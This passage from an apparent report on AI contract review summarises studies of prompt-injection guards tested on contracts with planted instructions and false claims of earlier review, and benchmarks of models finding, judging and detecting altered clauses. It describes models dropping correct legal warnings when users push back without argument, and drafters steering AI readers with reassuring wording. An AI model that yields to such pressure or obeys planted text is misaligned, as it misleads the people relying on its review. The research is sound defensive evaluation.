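Zhang and colleagues put the cost of checking all the résumés for invisible text at about $20. General-purpose detectors, which look only at the words, did badly on a test set of 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. Prompt Guard caught five of the 100. DataSentinel caught 87 but flagged almost everything else too, so fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. A hidden list of skills reads like any other, so only its invisibility distinguishes it. A check for invisibility would therefore not catch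 a planted clause in visible text.

### Eleven guards and 1,193 contracts

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) studied visible planted text in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. They tested eleven guards, small classifiers that screen text for prompt injection before the main model reads it. No one had previously published a false positive rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged) for any guard on legal contracts. All three work for Ivo AI, which sells contract review, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

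The researchers used two collections of commercial contracts, 683 from a private source and 510 public ones that American companies had filed with the securities regulator. Most of the guards can read only about 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers cut each contract into pieces and counted it as flagged if the guard flagged any piece. This is a severe test, because a low error rate per piece becomes a high error rate per contract. The typical contract had 13 pieces, so a guard that wrongly flagged 5% of pieces would flag about 49% of such contracts if its errors were independent.

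To measure detection, the researchers took 60 contracts from each collection and inserted nine different instructions into each, one at a time. All nine were meant to control how an AI reader would answer a question about service levels, which are measurable promises such as a minimum uptime. The last two columns below show roughly how often a detector gave the tampered contract a higher score than its original. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

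| Detector | False positives, private | False positives, public | Detection, private | Detection, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.681 | 0.563 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100.00% | 0.828 | 0.588 |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.476 | 0.646 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 | 0.519 |
| Prompt Guard 1, 86M | 17.42% | 6.08% | 0.702 | 0.652 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.888 |
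| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.648 | 0.682 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 | 0.506 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.513 | 0.493 |
| Five text patterns | 0.29% | 0.00% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 | 0.969 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

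The two guards at the top flagged every public contract, so their alarms cannot help distinguish contracts with planted text from clean ones. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 never raised a false alarm, but it detected planted text no better than chance. ProtectAI's second version flagged about a hundred times as many clean private contracts as its first, so a buyer cannot assume that a newer guard is better.

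The "five text patterns" are a simple search for stock phrases from well-known attacks. The researchers wrote the patterns before looking at any contracts. The search caught 22.2% of the planted instructions, or two of the nine types, and wrongly flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones. No guard both caught more planted instructions and raised fewer false alarms. Horizon Labs caught more (38.0% on the private contracts and 31.5% on the public ones, when allowed a 1% false positive rate) but also raised more false alarms.

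Horizon Labs' guard is also the only one trained specifically on instructions planted in documents. But it often scored a contract higher after the researchers inserted harmless text, so part of its apparent skill was detecting that someone had edited the document.

### Why the guards failed

Most guards responded more to how an instruction was worded than to what it asked for. The researchers built 504 short sentences that varied both, and some of the instructions were harmless. A good guard should flag harmful instructions much more often than harmless ones. Among the guards, Wolf Defender had the largest gap between the two rates, at 27.9 percentage points, and most of the others were under 10. The gap was 94.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 97.9 for Claude Opus 4.8.

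Length also made attacks harder to detect. Several guards flagged blunt, chatbot-style attacks in isolation but missed them when they were surrounded by hundreds of words of ordinary contract text. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four blunt attacks in isolation, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them. Instructions written in the style of a clause were harder still to detect, and the guards that correctly passed most clean contracts usually missed these instructions even in isolation.

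DistilBERT and deepset had the worst false positive rates because they flagged nearly any passage of contract language longer than about 20 tokens, which is shorter than a typical sentence. Developers built most of these guards for chat, where a message full of "shall" and "notwithstanding" is unusual.

A company could not solve the problem by testing all eleven detectors and picking the best one, because their scores depend on the subject of the attack. When the researchers changed the subject from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's detection score on the private contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765, and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

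None of the guards detected false claims of earlier review in contracts. The researchers tested three such claims. Only one guard recognised any of them in isolation, and inside contracts it flagged them no more often than harmless insertions. The guards were designed to find instructions, and a false claim contains none. But a sophisticated drafter would probably prefer false claims, because anyone challenged about one could pass it off as a mistake.

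### Asking a larger model to check

The two Claude models in the table are general-purpose language models. The researchers told them to look for planted text using a two-part test of whom a passage addresses and what effect it would have. Both models did far better than the guards, and both caught some of the false claims of earlier review. Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, caught more of those claims than Opus, which applied the test to them too strictly.

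Haiku's main fault was raising false alarms. It flagged a harmless request, that AI summaries include the contract's date, in about 80% of the private contracts where the researchers inserted it. They therefore tried a two-stage check, in which Haiku read everything and Opus reviewed only what Haiku had flagged. On the private contracts, this removed all the false alarms and matched Opus's precision for less than a sixth of the cost. The two-stage check's recall, the share of harmful items caught, was 90% for the nine planted instructions, the same as Haiku's alone. The second stage added only 0.02 cents per contract.

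The two-stage check can miss false claims of earlier review because Opus makes the final decision and can reject correct warnings from Haiku. A company that worries more about missing these claims than about false alarms might do better to send Haiku's flags straight to a person.

The figures for Claude probably rest on fewer contracts than those for the guards. The paper says its false positive rates cover every contract in each collection, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 gives 1.67%, and none out of 510 gives 5.00%. The rates do match one and three contracts out of 60, the number used in the attack tests. If the two-stage check's rate of zero also comes from 60 contracts, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. This hardly affects the comparison with the worst guards, but it makes the finding of no false alarms less certain.

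The same team wrote both the nine attacks and Claude's instructions, which may have helped Claude. To reduce this bias, the team had GPT-6 Astra Light, a model from a different company, write new attacks without seeing the originals. Most guards did about as well on these as before, but PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 did much worse. Other researchers can check the main results, because the team released its attacks, and anyone can get the public contracts.

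The study covered only English-language commercial contracts. It did not test invisible text or measure whether the planted text would have fooled an AI reader. GPT-4o's reaction to the blunt commands in scientific papers showed that a model can notice an instruction without obeying it. But a model that reliably finds planted text when told to look for it may still follow that text without noticing it when asked to summarise the contract.

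### When most alarms are false

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose one contract in 1,000 contains planted text, and a company uses Haiku alone, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1.67%. Out of 100,000 contracts:

- 100 contain planted text, and Haiku flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and Haiku flags 1.67% of them, or about 1,668.
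- Haiku therefore flags 1,758 contracts, of which 90, or about 5%, are real cases.

In general, if p is the share of contracts with planted text, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are real = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The answer depends heavily on p, which nobody knows for contracts. The second row below uses a stricter setting from the study, which kept only flags Haiku was at least 95% confident about.

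| Contracts with planted text | Recall | False positive rate | Flags per 100,000 contracts | Real share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1.67% | 1,758 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 84.4% | 0.53% | 614 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1.67% | 2,553 | 35% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1.67% | 1,679 | 0.5% |

A tool may still be worth having even if 95% of its alarms are false. A company that receives 1,000 contracts a year would get about 18 flags, one of them real. At five minutes per flagged passage, reading them would take an hour and a half a year. With DistilBERT's false positive rate on the private contracts, the same company would get more than 900 flags, and its staff would soon stop reading them.

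How the company responds to a flag therefore matters. Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a lawyer instead of blocking the contract automatically. They also found that some guards' scores depended almost entirely on which contract was being checked, regardless of the text the researchers had inserted. If a supplier's ordinary form set off such a guard, the supplier would be falsely accused with every new deal.

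## How well do AI readers notice unfair or altered clauses?

Most one-sided terms contain no planted instructions, so an AI reader has to spot them in ordinary contract language. It may have to find a clause, judge whether it is unfair, or notice that someone has changed it or that it contradicts another clause. In published tests, models were fairly good at finding common clauses and poor at finding rare ones. They caught about nine in ten unfair consumer terms but also flagged many fair ones. They were worst at noticing alterations, and rewording the question could change their answers a lot. Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the best models of late 2026 probably do better.

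### Finding a clause

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 real commercial contracts. Each model was given a whole contract and a question about one of 41 kinds of clause, such as "What is the notice period required to terminate renewal?" It had to copy the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". Law students supervised by experienced lawyers had already marked the correct sentences, and about 30% of the questions had relevant sentences in the contract.

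The main score, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of reported clauses that are correct. A second score, F2, gives more weight to recall. If P is precision and R is recall, then:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

The published table gives only F1 and F2, but precision and recall can be calculated from those two scores. GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.641 and F2 of 0.672 imply a precision of about 0.60 and a recall of about 0.69. In the table below, the second and fourth columns of figures are estimates calculated this way, and the other two are published.

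| Model | F1 | Clauses found in full | Wrongly answered "no related clause" | Gave a clause where none existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 69% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking mode | 0.540 | 49% | 11.0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 62% | 2.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 71% | 1.1% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 0.475 | 35% | 30.6% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 31% | 0.0% | 85% |

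An answer counted as correct only if it covered the whole marked passage. GPT-4.1 found 69% of the clauses in full, wrongly answered "no related clause" for 7%, and copied incomplete or wrong text for the other 24%. A user can use an incomplete answer to find roughly where to look, but has no reason to look after being told that there is no related clause. The average contract contained about 12 of the 41 kinds of clause, so GPT-4.1 wrongly denied that a clause existed nearly once per contract. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about once in every seven contracts, and the compressed version of Qwen3 8B did so nearly four times per contract.

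A model that seldom wrongly reports a clause as missing is not necessarily reliable, because it may hardly ever report one as missing at all. Liu and colleagues call Gemma 3 4B's rate of zero such errors impressive, but the model also produced a clause for about 85% of the questions that had no answer. If a tenant asked it whether a lease allowed early termination, it would probably show some clause even if the lease had none on the subject.

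Law firms have a reason to prefer small models, which can run on their own computers without sending a client's contract to anyone else, but these models missed the most clauses. Compressing Qwen3 8B to use a quarter of the memory raised its rate of wrong denials from 24.8% to 30.6%. Letting models reason at length before answering (thinking mode) did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen3 4B's F1 score from 0.411 to 0.075 and raised Qwen3 8B's slightly.

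Accuracy also depended on the type of clause. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the best F1 score overall, scored around 0.9 on the contract's governing law and the names of the parties. Both it and Gemma 3 12B scored close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. The uncapped liability category includes exemptions from a cap for particular kinds of breach, which is what the customer in the earlier software example needed to recover the other $780,000 of its loss. The strict scoring rule may exaggerate the weakness, because it counts an answer that leaves out half a sentence as a miss, but the same rule applied to the easy clauses.

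These models all date from around mid-2025. Today's best models probably score higher, but a small model running on an office computer may not have improved as much.

### Judging whether a clause is unfair

Much of the research on unfair clauses uses data from CLAUDETTE, a system that the researcher Marco Lippi and colleagues introduced in 2019 to detect potentially unfair terms of service. Legal experts marked clauses in real online contracts under a European Union directive on unfair consumer terms. They used eight categories, which Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, set out:

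| Category | What the clause does |
|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | Limits or excludes what the company must pay |
| Unilateral termination | Lets the company end or suspend the service alone |
| Unilateral change | Lets the company alter the terms alone |
| Content removal | Lets the company delete what users have posted |
| Arbitration | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator |
| Jurisdiction | Fixes which courts can hear a dispute |
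| Choice of law | Fixes which country's law applies |
| Contract by using | Treats use of the website as acceptance of the terms |

The version that most studies now use has 9,414 clauses in English, of which 1,032, or 11%, carry the label "unfair".

A developer can build a detector from this data by fine-tuning a model on the labelled clauses, or can describe unfair terms in a prompt and ask a general-purpose model to classify each clause. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods and reported much better results from fine-tuning. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 89% precision and 89% recall after fine-tuning. GPT-4o, working from a prompt, had the same recall but only 29% precision.

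The comparison is misleading, however, because the figures show that the prompted and fine-tuned models were not tested on the same set of clauses, although the paper reports that they were. GPT-4o's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 11% of the test clauses were unfair, as in the full data, while BERT's are consistent only if about half were. Juttu and colleagues did build a balanced subset for training and testing. As with planted text, precision depends partly on how common the bad items are. The last two columns below correct for this by applying each model's calculated false positive rate to the full data's mix of fair and unfair clauses.

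| Model | Method | Recall | Published precision | False positive rate | Precision if 11% of clauses are unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 89% | 89% | 12% | 49% |
| SaulLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 98% | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| o3-mini | Prompted | 91% | 43% | 15% | 43% |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 90% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 89% | 29% | 26% | 29% |

In a document with 100 clauses, 11 of them unfair, each of these models would catch about 10 or all 11 of the unfair ones. BERT would also wrongly flag about 10 fair clauses, o3-mini 13 and GPT-4o 24. BERT's advantage over o3-mini, the best prompted model, is about three fewer false alarms. That difference could be due to chance, because BERT's false positive rate was measured on only about 100 fair clauses.

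Fine-tuning did not always work. TinyLlama, a very small model, caught only about half of the unfair clauses, and two larger general-purpose Llama models did little better than guessing. SaulLM-7B, already trained on millions of legal documents, caught almost all of the unfair clauses but also flagged nearly a third of the fair ones.

Juttu and colleagues also ran BERT on 937 clauses taken from websites. It flagged 188, or 20%, which is the share expected from the corrected figures if 11% of the clauses were unfair. The paper does not report how many of these flags were right.

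Badhe and Tiwari tested a newer, small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the generation before Google's current Gemini 4. With only the official definitions in its prompt, it caught 95% of 171 unfair clauses but wrongly flagged 74 of 179 lawful ones (41%). The test was harder than reviewing ordinary terms of service because the lawful clauses contained words typical of unfair ones. The model wrongly flagged just over half of the lawful clauses about liability or the scope of the service, and 18% of lawful termination clauses that gave both sides the same right.

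The researchers then had a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, study the small model's mistakes on 480 labelled clauses and write a "decision playbook" of 11 rules. These rules are only for classifying clauses, whereas the playbooks described earlier set out negotiating positions. The small model checks the exceptions in each group before the prohibitions, and every rule states when it does not apply. With the playbook in its prompt, the small model sorted clauses into three groups (lawful, unfair in substance and unfair in procedure) with 86% accuracy, up from 75%. The playbook corrected 46 mistakes and introduced nine. The combined F1 score for telling fair clauses from unfair ones rose from 80% to 86%, and the model stopped flagging lawful termination clauses as unfair.

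Many of the false alarms came from vague instructions, which a consumer organisation could fix without training a model. It would still need a few hundred clauses labelled by lawyers.

These results only partly apply to other contracts. CLAUDETTE tests one clause at a time, so a detector could not identify a clause made meaningless by a definition many pages earlier. The labels also follow consumer law, so they are a poor guide to contracts between companies. Some of the labelled clauses may have been in the models' training data, since the dataset has been public for years.

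A drafter can also reword a clause to try to evade a detector. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) cites earlier research finding that classifiers for unfair clauses were highly sensitive to small changes in phrasing.

### Noticing that a clause has changed

A reader who has the previous draft can find every altered word with ordinary comparison software, without AI, but judging what the changes do is harder. Without that draft, the only evidence of a change may be that the clause no longer fits the rest of the contract or the law.

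In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could work from that kind of evidence. (Their benchmark is unrelated to Narayanan and Singh's drafting framework, also named CLAUSE.) For the benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash inserted flaws into about 1,100 American commercial contracts and confidentiality agreements, producing more than 7,500 altered versions, most with several changes.

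Each of the five types of flaw could conflict with either another clause or the law, which makes ten kinds. One change narrowed the definition of "Content" from any medium to "only text and images", although a later section still granted rights to perform the content in public. The narrowed definition of "Data Breach" in the earlier software example works in much the same way.

In the first test, the models answered yes or no when asked whether a contract contained any discrepancy. In another, they were asked to list every flawed passage, and a listed passage counted as a match if it shared at least one sentence with an inserted change. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest of the four models, on the commercial contracts.

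| Type of flaw | Accuracy, conflict with a clause | Passages missed, conflict with a clause | Accuracy, conflict with the law | Passages missed, conflict with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 48% | 49% | 48% | 50% |
| Inconsistency | 47% | 55% | 48% | 69% |
| Misaligned terminology | 48% | 55% | 47% | 42% |
| Omission | 50% | 59% | 48% | 66% |
| Structural flaw | 48% | 43% | 49% | 46% |

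The yes-or-no scores are no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised more than 90% of the altered contracts, but only because it answered yes to nearly every contract, altered or original. Some of its yes answers on the originals may have been correct, since real contracts contain inconsistencies of their own and the scoring treated every original as clean. GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time on the commercial contracts. Weak reading alone would not produce a score that far below chance, so the test's design or scoring may also be flawed.

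The lists of passages are better evidence because they show whether a model found the change itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed between 42% and 69% of the changes, depending on the type, and GPT-4o-mini missed between 68% and 90%. About 80% of the passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash listed matched no inserted change. According to the paper's text, showing the models a worked example reduced misses and increased false alarms, but its detailed figures mostly show fewer false alarms and slightly more misses.

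Omissions were among the hardest flaws to find, and they can be expensive. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite an American case, *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a contract lacked a clause waiving consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee for the work.

The models also had to explain each flaw. Two other models acted as judges and scored the explanations from 0 to 5. The ranges below show the two judges' average scores across all ten kinds of change in the commercial contracts.

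| Quality of the explanation | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.7–4.0 | 4.0–4.4 | 4.0–4.3 | 3.5–4.1 |
| Legal reasoning | 2.3–2.6 | 2.9–3.0 | 3.0–3.1 | 2.2–2.4 |
| Accuracy | 2.1–2.6 | 2.6–3.0 | 2.4–3.0 | 2.2–2.4 |
| Completeness | 1.4–2.0 | 1.8–2.5 | 1.9–2.5 | 1.4–1.8 |

Every model wrote clearly but left a lot out. When they had to name the law that a clause broke, all of them averaged below 14%. Someone without a lawyer could easily mistake a clear explanation for a correct one.

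The benchmark has weaknesses. Gemini models both inserted the flaws and screened them. Three researchers in language technology then checked a sample of the changes and accepted 98.6%, but none of them took part as a lawyer. Some of the supposed conflicts with the law are debatable. In one, the parties "agree to attempt to act in good faith", which the benchmark treats as breaking a California statute, although a court might apply the statutory duty anyway. All four models tested were small or inexpensive and dated from 2024 and 2025. The results are a fair warning about cheap tools of that period, but they are little evidence of how a 2026 flagship model would perform.

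More recent work has tried to make a model's findings easier to check. *ContraVis* (2026), a prototype for reviewing contradictions, requires the model to quote the conflicting passages word for word and highlights them in the contract. A reviewer can reject a mistaken flag in seconds, but the tool doesn't highlight conflicts the model misses.

### How the question sways the answer

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. He asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 legal questions in English, German and Polish, wording each question in five ways. The German and Polish tasks were about void or abusive contract clauses.

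In English, the models tended to answer "no". When Braun turned a neutral choice between two options into a yes-or-no question, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also gave more "no" answers when he asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite.

The wording affected answers on the German and Polish clauses just as much, but not in a consistent direction. The next table shows how many of the same 755 German clauses each model effectively classified as void.

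| Question | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this clause valid or void? | 623 | 612 | 342 | 311 |
| Is this clause valid? | 472 | 596 | 383 | 721 |
| Do you agree that this clause is valid? | 521 | 424 | 148 | 672 |
| Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | 520 | 680 | 270 | 642 |

When the question changed from "valid or void?" to "valid?", GPT-4o called 151 fewer clauses void, while Llama 3.1 8B called more than twice as many void. On 3,453 Polish clauses, the number that GPT-4o placed in one of the two categories ranged from 865 to 1,955.

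Braun required one-word answers and tried only one version of each wording. A model that explains its reasoning might answer more consistently, and some of the variation is random. But a person who pastes in a clause and asks "Is this OK?" can't tell whether another wording would have produced a different answer.

Later studies suggest that models are still sensitive to how a question is worded. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that a model could be accurate on each wording separately and still change its answers from one wording to another. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tested 14 models as judges, for example deciding whether a statement was true, and found that the framing of the question affected all of them. Llama models tended to agree with the framed statement, while OpenAI's GPT models tended to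 reject it. Neither study used contracts, but if the pattern holds for them, two tenants who ask "Is this clause unfair?" about the same lease could get different answers partly because their chatbots come from different companies.

Users can also talk a model out of a correct answer. Kancelaria Skarbiec reports a 2026 study by Devadiga and Lakshman that tested models on 180 legal questions and contract clauses. When the user pushed back without any legal argument, the models abandoned a correct answer 62% of the time. A purchasing manager eager to sign may therefore get a model to withdraw a valid warning just by typing "surely this is standard?"

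Asking the question both ways is an easy precaution. If the model answers yes to both "Is this clause fair to the buyer?" and "Is this clause unfair to the buyer?", the user at least knows that neither answer is reliable.

### How the clause's tone sways the answer

The drafting party chooses the wording of the clause, though not the counterparty's question about it. Evidence from court decisions suggests that tone can matter. *AFL-Law* (Malhotra and Dawar, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts on 100 Indian Supreme Court cases stayed the same when the presentation changed but nothing legally relevant did. Some versions added a cue from an authority, some framed the case persuasively, and others were translated. The study tested GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort, Llama 4 and two versions of Grok 4.

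According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, an irrelevant authority cue changed the verdict in 37% of cases for one version of Grok and 33% for Llama 4. In the most extreme condition, framing that favoured one side changed up to 100% of verdicts. More reasoning did not reduce GPT-5.4's sensitivity to framing, which went from 71% to 76%, but a difference of about five cases in a hundred is too small to show that reasoning increased the sensitivity.

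These models are from 2026, so old technology doesn't explain the findings. But Supreme Court cases are often close, and in a close case a small influence can change the answer. Whether a contract caps liability at one month's fees is a much simpler question.

An older experiment by Chen and colleagues, also described by Kancelaria Skarbiec, supports this distinction. They added a fake reference to the worse of two answers and asked models to choose between them. The reference changed GPT-4's choice in 4% to 9% of cases when one answer was clearly better, and in 40% when the answers were about equally good.

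By contrast, *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that models applying fixed rules could largely ignore emotional stories that were irrelevant to the decision. But a claim of market acceptance is at least presented as relevant, so it may still sway a model that can ignore emotional stories.

Robert Nogacki, the founder of Kancelaria Skarbiec, argues that drafters could exploit this weakness in contracts, a technique he calls "contractual steganography". A drafter might write into a clause that it is a standard allocation of risk, generally accepted in such transactions. A human reader skips such phrases out of boredom, but an AI reader might treat them as evidence that the clause is fair. The clause contains no instruction, so guards against prompt injection would probably miss it.

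Nogacki acknowledges that this hypothesis is untested. He knows of no controlled experiment that has measured the effect in contracts, and he has withdrawn some claims from an earlier version of the essay, including one that Gemini would assess contracts more optimistically than Claude. His closest evidence is the experiment in which hidden text raised GPT-4o's ratings of scientific papers. Unlike a visible contract clause, that text was invisible and carried a tag that imitated the user's own message. It also stopped working when the user had asked for a negative review. Similarly, an AI reader firmly instructed to look for risks to the buyer may be harder to mislead than one given a vague request for an assessment.

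A clause described in the contract as standard may well be standard, so an AI reader that ignored every such description would sometimes discard useful information. Nogacki advises running the review twice, once with the reassuring phrases removed, and having a lawyer look at any clause whose assessment changes.

### One clause, two questions

An invented clause shows how much can depend on the question. A manufacturer is buying a machine for $200,000 and has already paid $40,000 of that as a deposit. Clause 9.3 reads:

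> In line with accepted market practice, if the Machine is Defective, the Seller will at its option repair it, replace it, or refund the price less the deposit. The Buyer must give notice within ten days of delivery. This is the Buyer's only remedy.

The definitions at the front of the contract add that "Defective" means that the machine failed the acceptance test at the seller's factory.

If the buyer asks an AI reader, "Is clause 9.3 risky?", it might plausibly answer that the risk is low, because repair, replacement or refund is a common remedy, and that the buyer should note the ten-day deadline. A lawyer who read only the clause might say the same, and the clause's opening words make that conclusion more likely.

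The buyer could instead write, "Using the definitions, list every loss the buyer cannot recover under clause 9.3." A correct answer would include at least these four rows. The first three assume the machine is worthless to the buyer, and all four leave aside any rights under the general law.

| What happens | Buyer recovers | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|
| The machine failed the factory test, and the seller chooses to give a refund | $160,000 | $40,000 |
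| The machine passed the factory test but does not work in the buyer's plant | $0 | $200,000 |
| The machine failed the factory test, but the buyer gives notice on day 11 | $0 | $200,000 |
| A fault stops production and costs the buyer $90,000 in lost sales | $0 | $90,000 |

The second row matters most. A seller will rarely ship a machine that has failed its own test, so the remedy will hardly ever apply. The clause seems fair under the general question because repair, replacement and refund sound generous, but the request for a list exposes the problem because the list depends on the word "Defective".

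Kancelaria Skarbiec recommends specific questions like this one because the buyer can check each item against the text. The advice is sensible, but the essay does not test it. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the inserted changes when it had to list flawed passages, and a buyer cannot tell from the list that an item is missing. The answer will also be wrong if the buyer pastes in clause 9.3 without the definitions, as people in a hurry often do. A buyer who has the whole contract could also ask about each capitalised term in the clause, which here would lead to the definition of "Defective".

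## How can a draft, or a drafting tool, be tested for slant?

No standard test for slant exists, but five methods each catch part of it. A reader can compare the draft with a trusted form, ask models to predict a hidden clause, or remove the reassuring phrases and see whether a review changes. Someone with access to the drafting tool can also swap the parties' names and compare the drafts. The fifth method is to use several models instead of one, which improves any of the other four, though models make many of the same mistakes. Researchers have tried parts of these methods, mostly on other tasks, but no published study seems to have measured how well any of them detects slant in contracts.

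### Comparing the draft with a trusted form

This is what a careful lawyer does anyway, and a language model can do much of the work.

1. Choose a form for the same kind of deal, under the same law, that the other side did not supply.
2. Copy each definition into the clauses that use it.
3. Break each clause of the form into single points, such as "there is a cap", "the cap is twelve months' fees" and "data breaches are exempt".
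4. Check whether the draft contains each point.
5. Repeat the check in the other direction, to find points in the draft that the form lacks.

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a two-way comparison of this kind for clauses on liability, insurance, indemnities and audits. Checking in one direction is not enough, because a draft can contain all three of the points above and also say that the vendor is not liable for anything its subcontractors do. Only step 5 would reveal that addition. Step 4 finds omissions, such as a missing right to leave a lease early. Step 2 deals with the narrow definition of "Data Breach" in the earlier software example, which a comparison of the liability clauses alone would miss because those clauses are identical.

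Models are likely to make mistakes on clauses with exceptions. ContractNLI tests whether a model can tell if a contract supports a given statement, and *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) notes that the paper introducing it singled out exceptions and negation as difficult. A drafter who wants to take back a right will usually do it with an "except" or an "unless", so a person should read those sentences.

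The result also depends on which form the draft is compared with. Vendor and customer forms differ widely, as Legal Evolution's figures on liability caps showed, so a vendor's draft will look normal beside another vendor's form. Comparing the draft with one form from each side is better, because it shows where the draft falls between the two.

It is better to compare a draft with several standard forms than with one. For *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025), researchers built a typical German contract for the sale of a company, about 11,300 words long in its two languages, and compared its headings with those of sample contracts in the form books that German lawyers use most. Its clauses appeared in 75% to 100% of the samples. A count like this quickly shows whether a clause is unusual, but it doesn't show how much liability a liability clause leaves, because it compares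 only headings.

### Hiding a clause and asking models to predict it

A clause is worth checking if it differs from what good language models predict from the rest of the contract, since a predictable clause is probably ordinary for that kind of deal. This idea predates chatbots. *A framework for anomaly detection using language modeling* (2019) points out that abnormal clauses in financial documents are often buried in standard text. It describes earlier work that looked for them by comparing the phrases in a company's filings with those in its previous filings and in similar companies' filings.

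Arbel and Hoffman's experiment provides much better evidence of what models can predict. They began with three real contracts from American lawsuits, chosen because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They hid one clause of each from the models, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and offered four possible outcomes in random order. One contract was a booking agreement between a talent agency and a rapper, and the dispute was whether the agency still earned its commission if the rapper was injured and the show was cancelled. The hidden clause said that it did, unless the agency's own gross negligence caused the cancellation.

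The other two disputes were about a law firm's fee when its client settles without telling it, and whether a manufacturer is owed payment for bottles it made because of a customer's forecast. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six models, each run 20 times. Arbel and Hoffman then gave the models a similar test on 119 recent contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator.

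| Readers and material | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Members of the public, three contracts | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, three contracts | 59% |
| Models, three contracts | 88% |
| Models, same contracts rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Models, contract title and question only | 68% |
| Models, 119 recent contracts | 87% |

Law students did slightly better than the public, but no difference between the human groups was statistically significant. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right every time on the three contracts, and the weakest, GLM 5.1, was right 70% of the time.

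The models did worse on details. A follow-up question asked about a finer point of each hidden clause, such as how the agency could lose its commission. People answered both questions correctly about 26% of the time and the models 54%. On the bottle contract, the models got the first question right in 84 runs and the follow-up wrong in all of them. They almost always chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract, even though the hidden clause allowed the manufacturer to charge a different one.

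The models' errors on the 119 contracts are the most useful evidence for detecting slant. All six models were right about 87 contracts and all six were wrong about five, while 15 contracts produced about three-quarters of the errors. Arbel and Hoffman, in an audit done with a model's help, found that the hidden clause in each of those five reversed the usual market or legal default. One clause let a licensee transfer its rights to anyone without asking the licensor. Across all 119 contracts, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the default and 59.8% when the clause reversed it.

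Arbel and Hoffman did not propose the method as an audit, so that use is an inference from their results. It would work roughly like this:

1. Remove one clause, along with anything else in the contract that repeats it.
2. Describe in neutral words an event that the clause would decide.
3. Write four plausible outcomes, one of which is the clause's real effect, and shuffle them.
4. Ask several models, each in a new session without web access.
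5. Read the clause closely if the models expect a different outcome.

Based on the published percentages, about 22 of the 119 clauses reversed a default. A typical model would have flagged 40% of those by failing to predict them, along with 6.4% of the ordinary clauses. In a set of 100 clauses with the same mix, it would flag about seven of the 18 unusual ones and miss the other 11, while also flagging about five of the 82 ordinary ones. Flagging a clause only when all six models failed to predict it would have produced no false alarms in this sample, but would have caught only five of the roughly 22 reversals.

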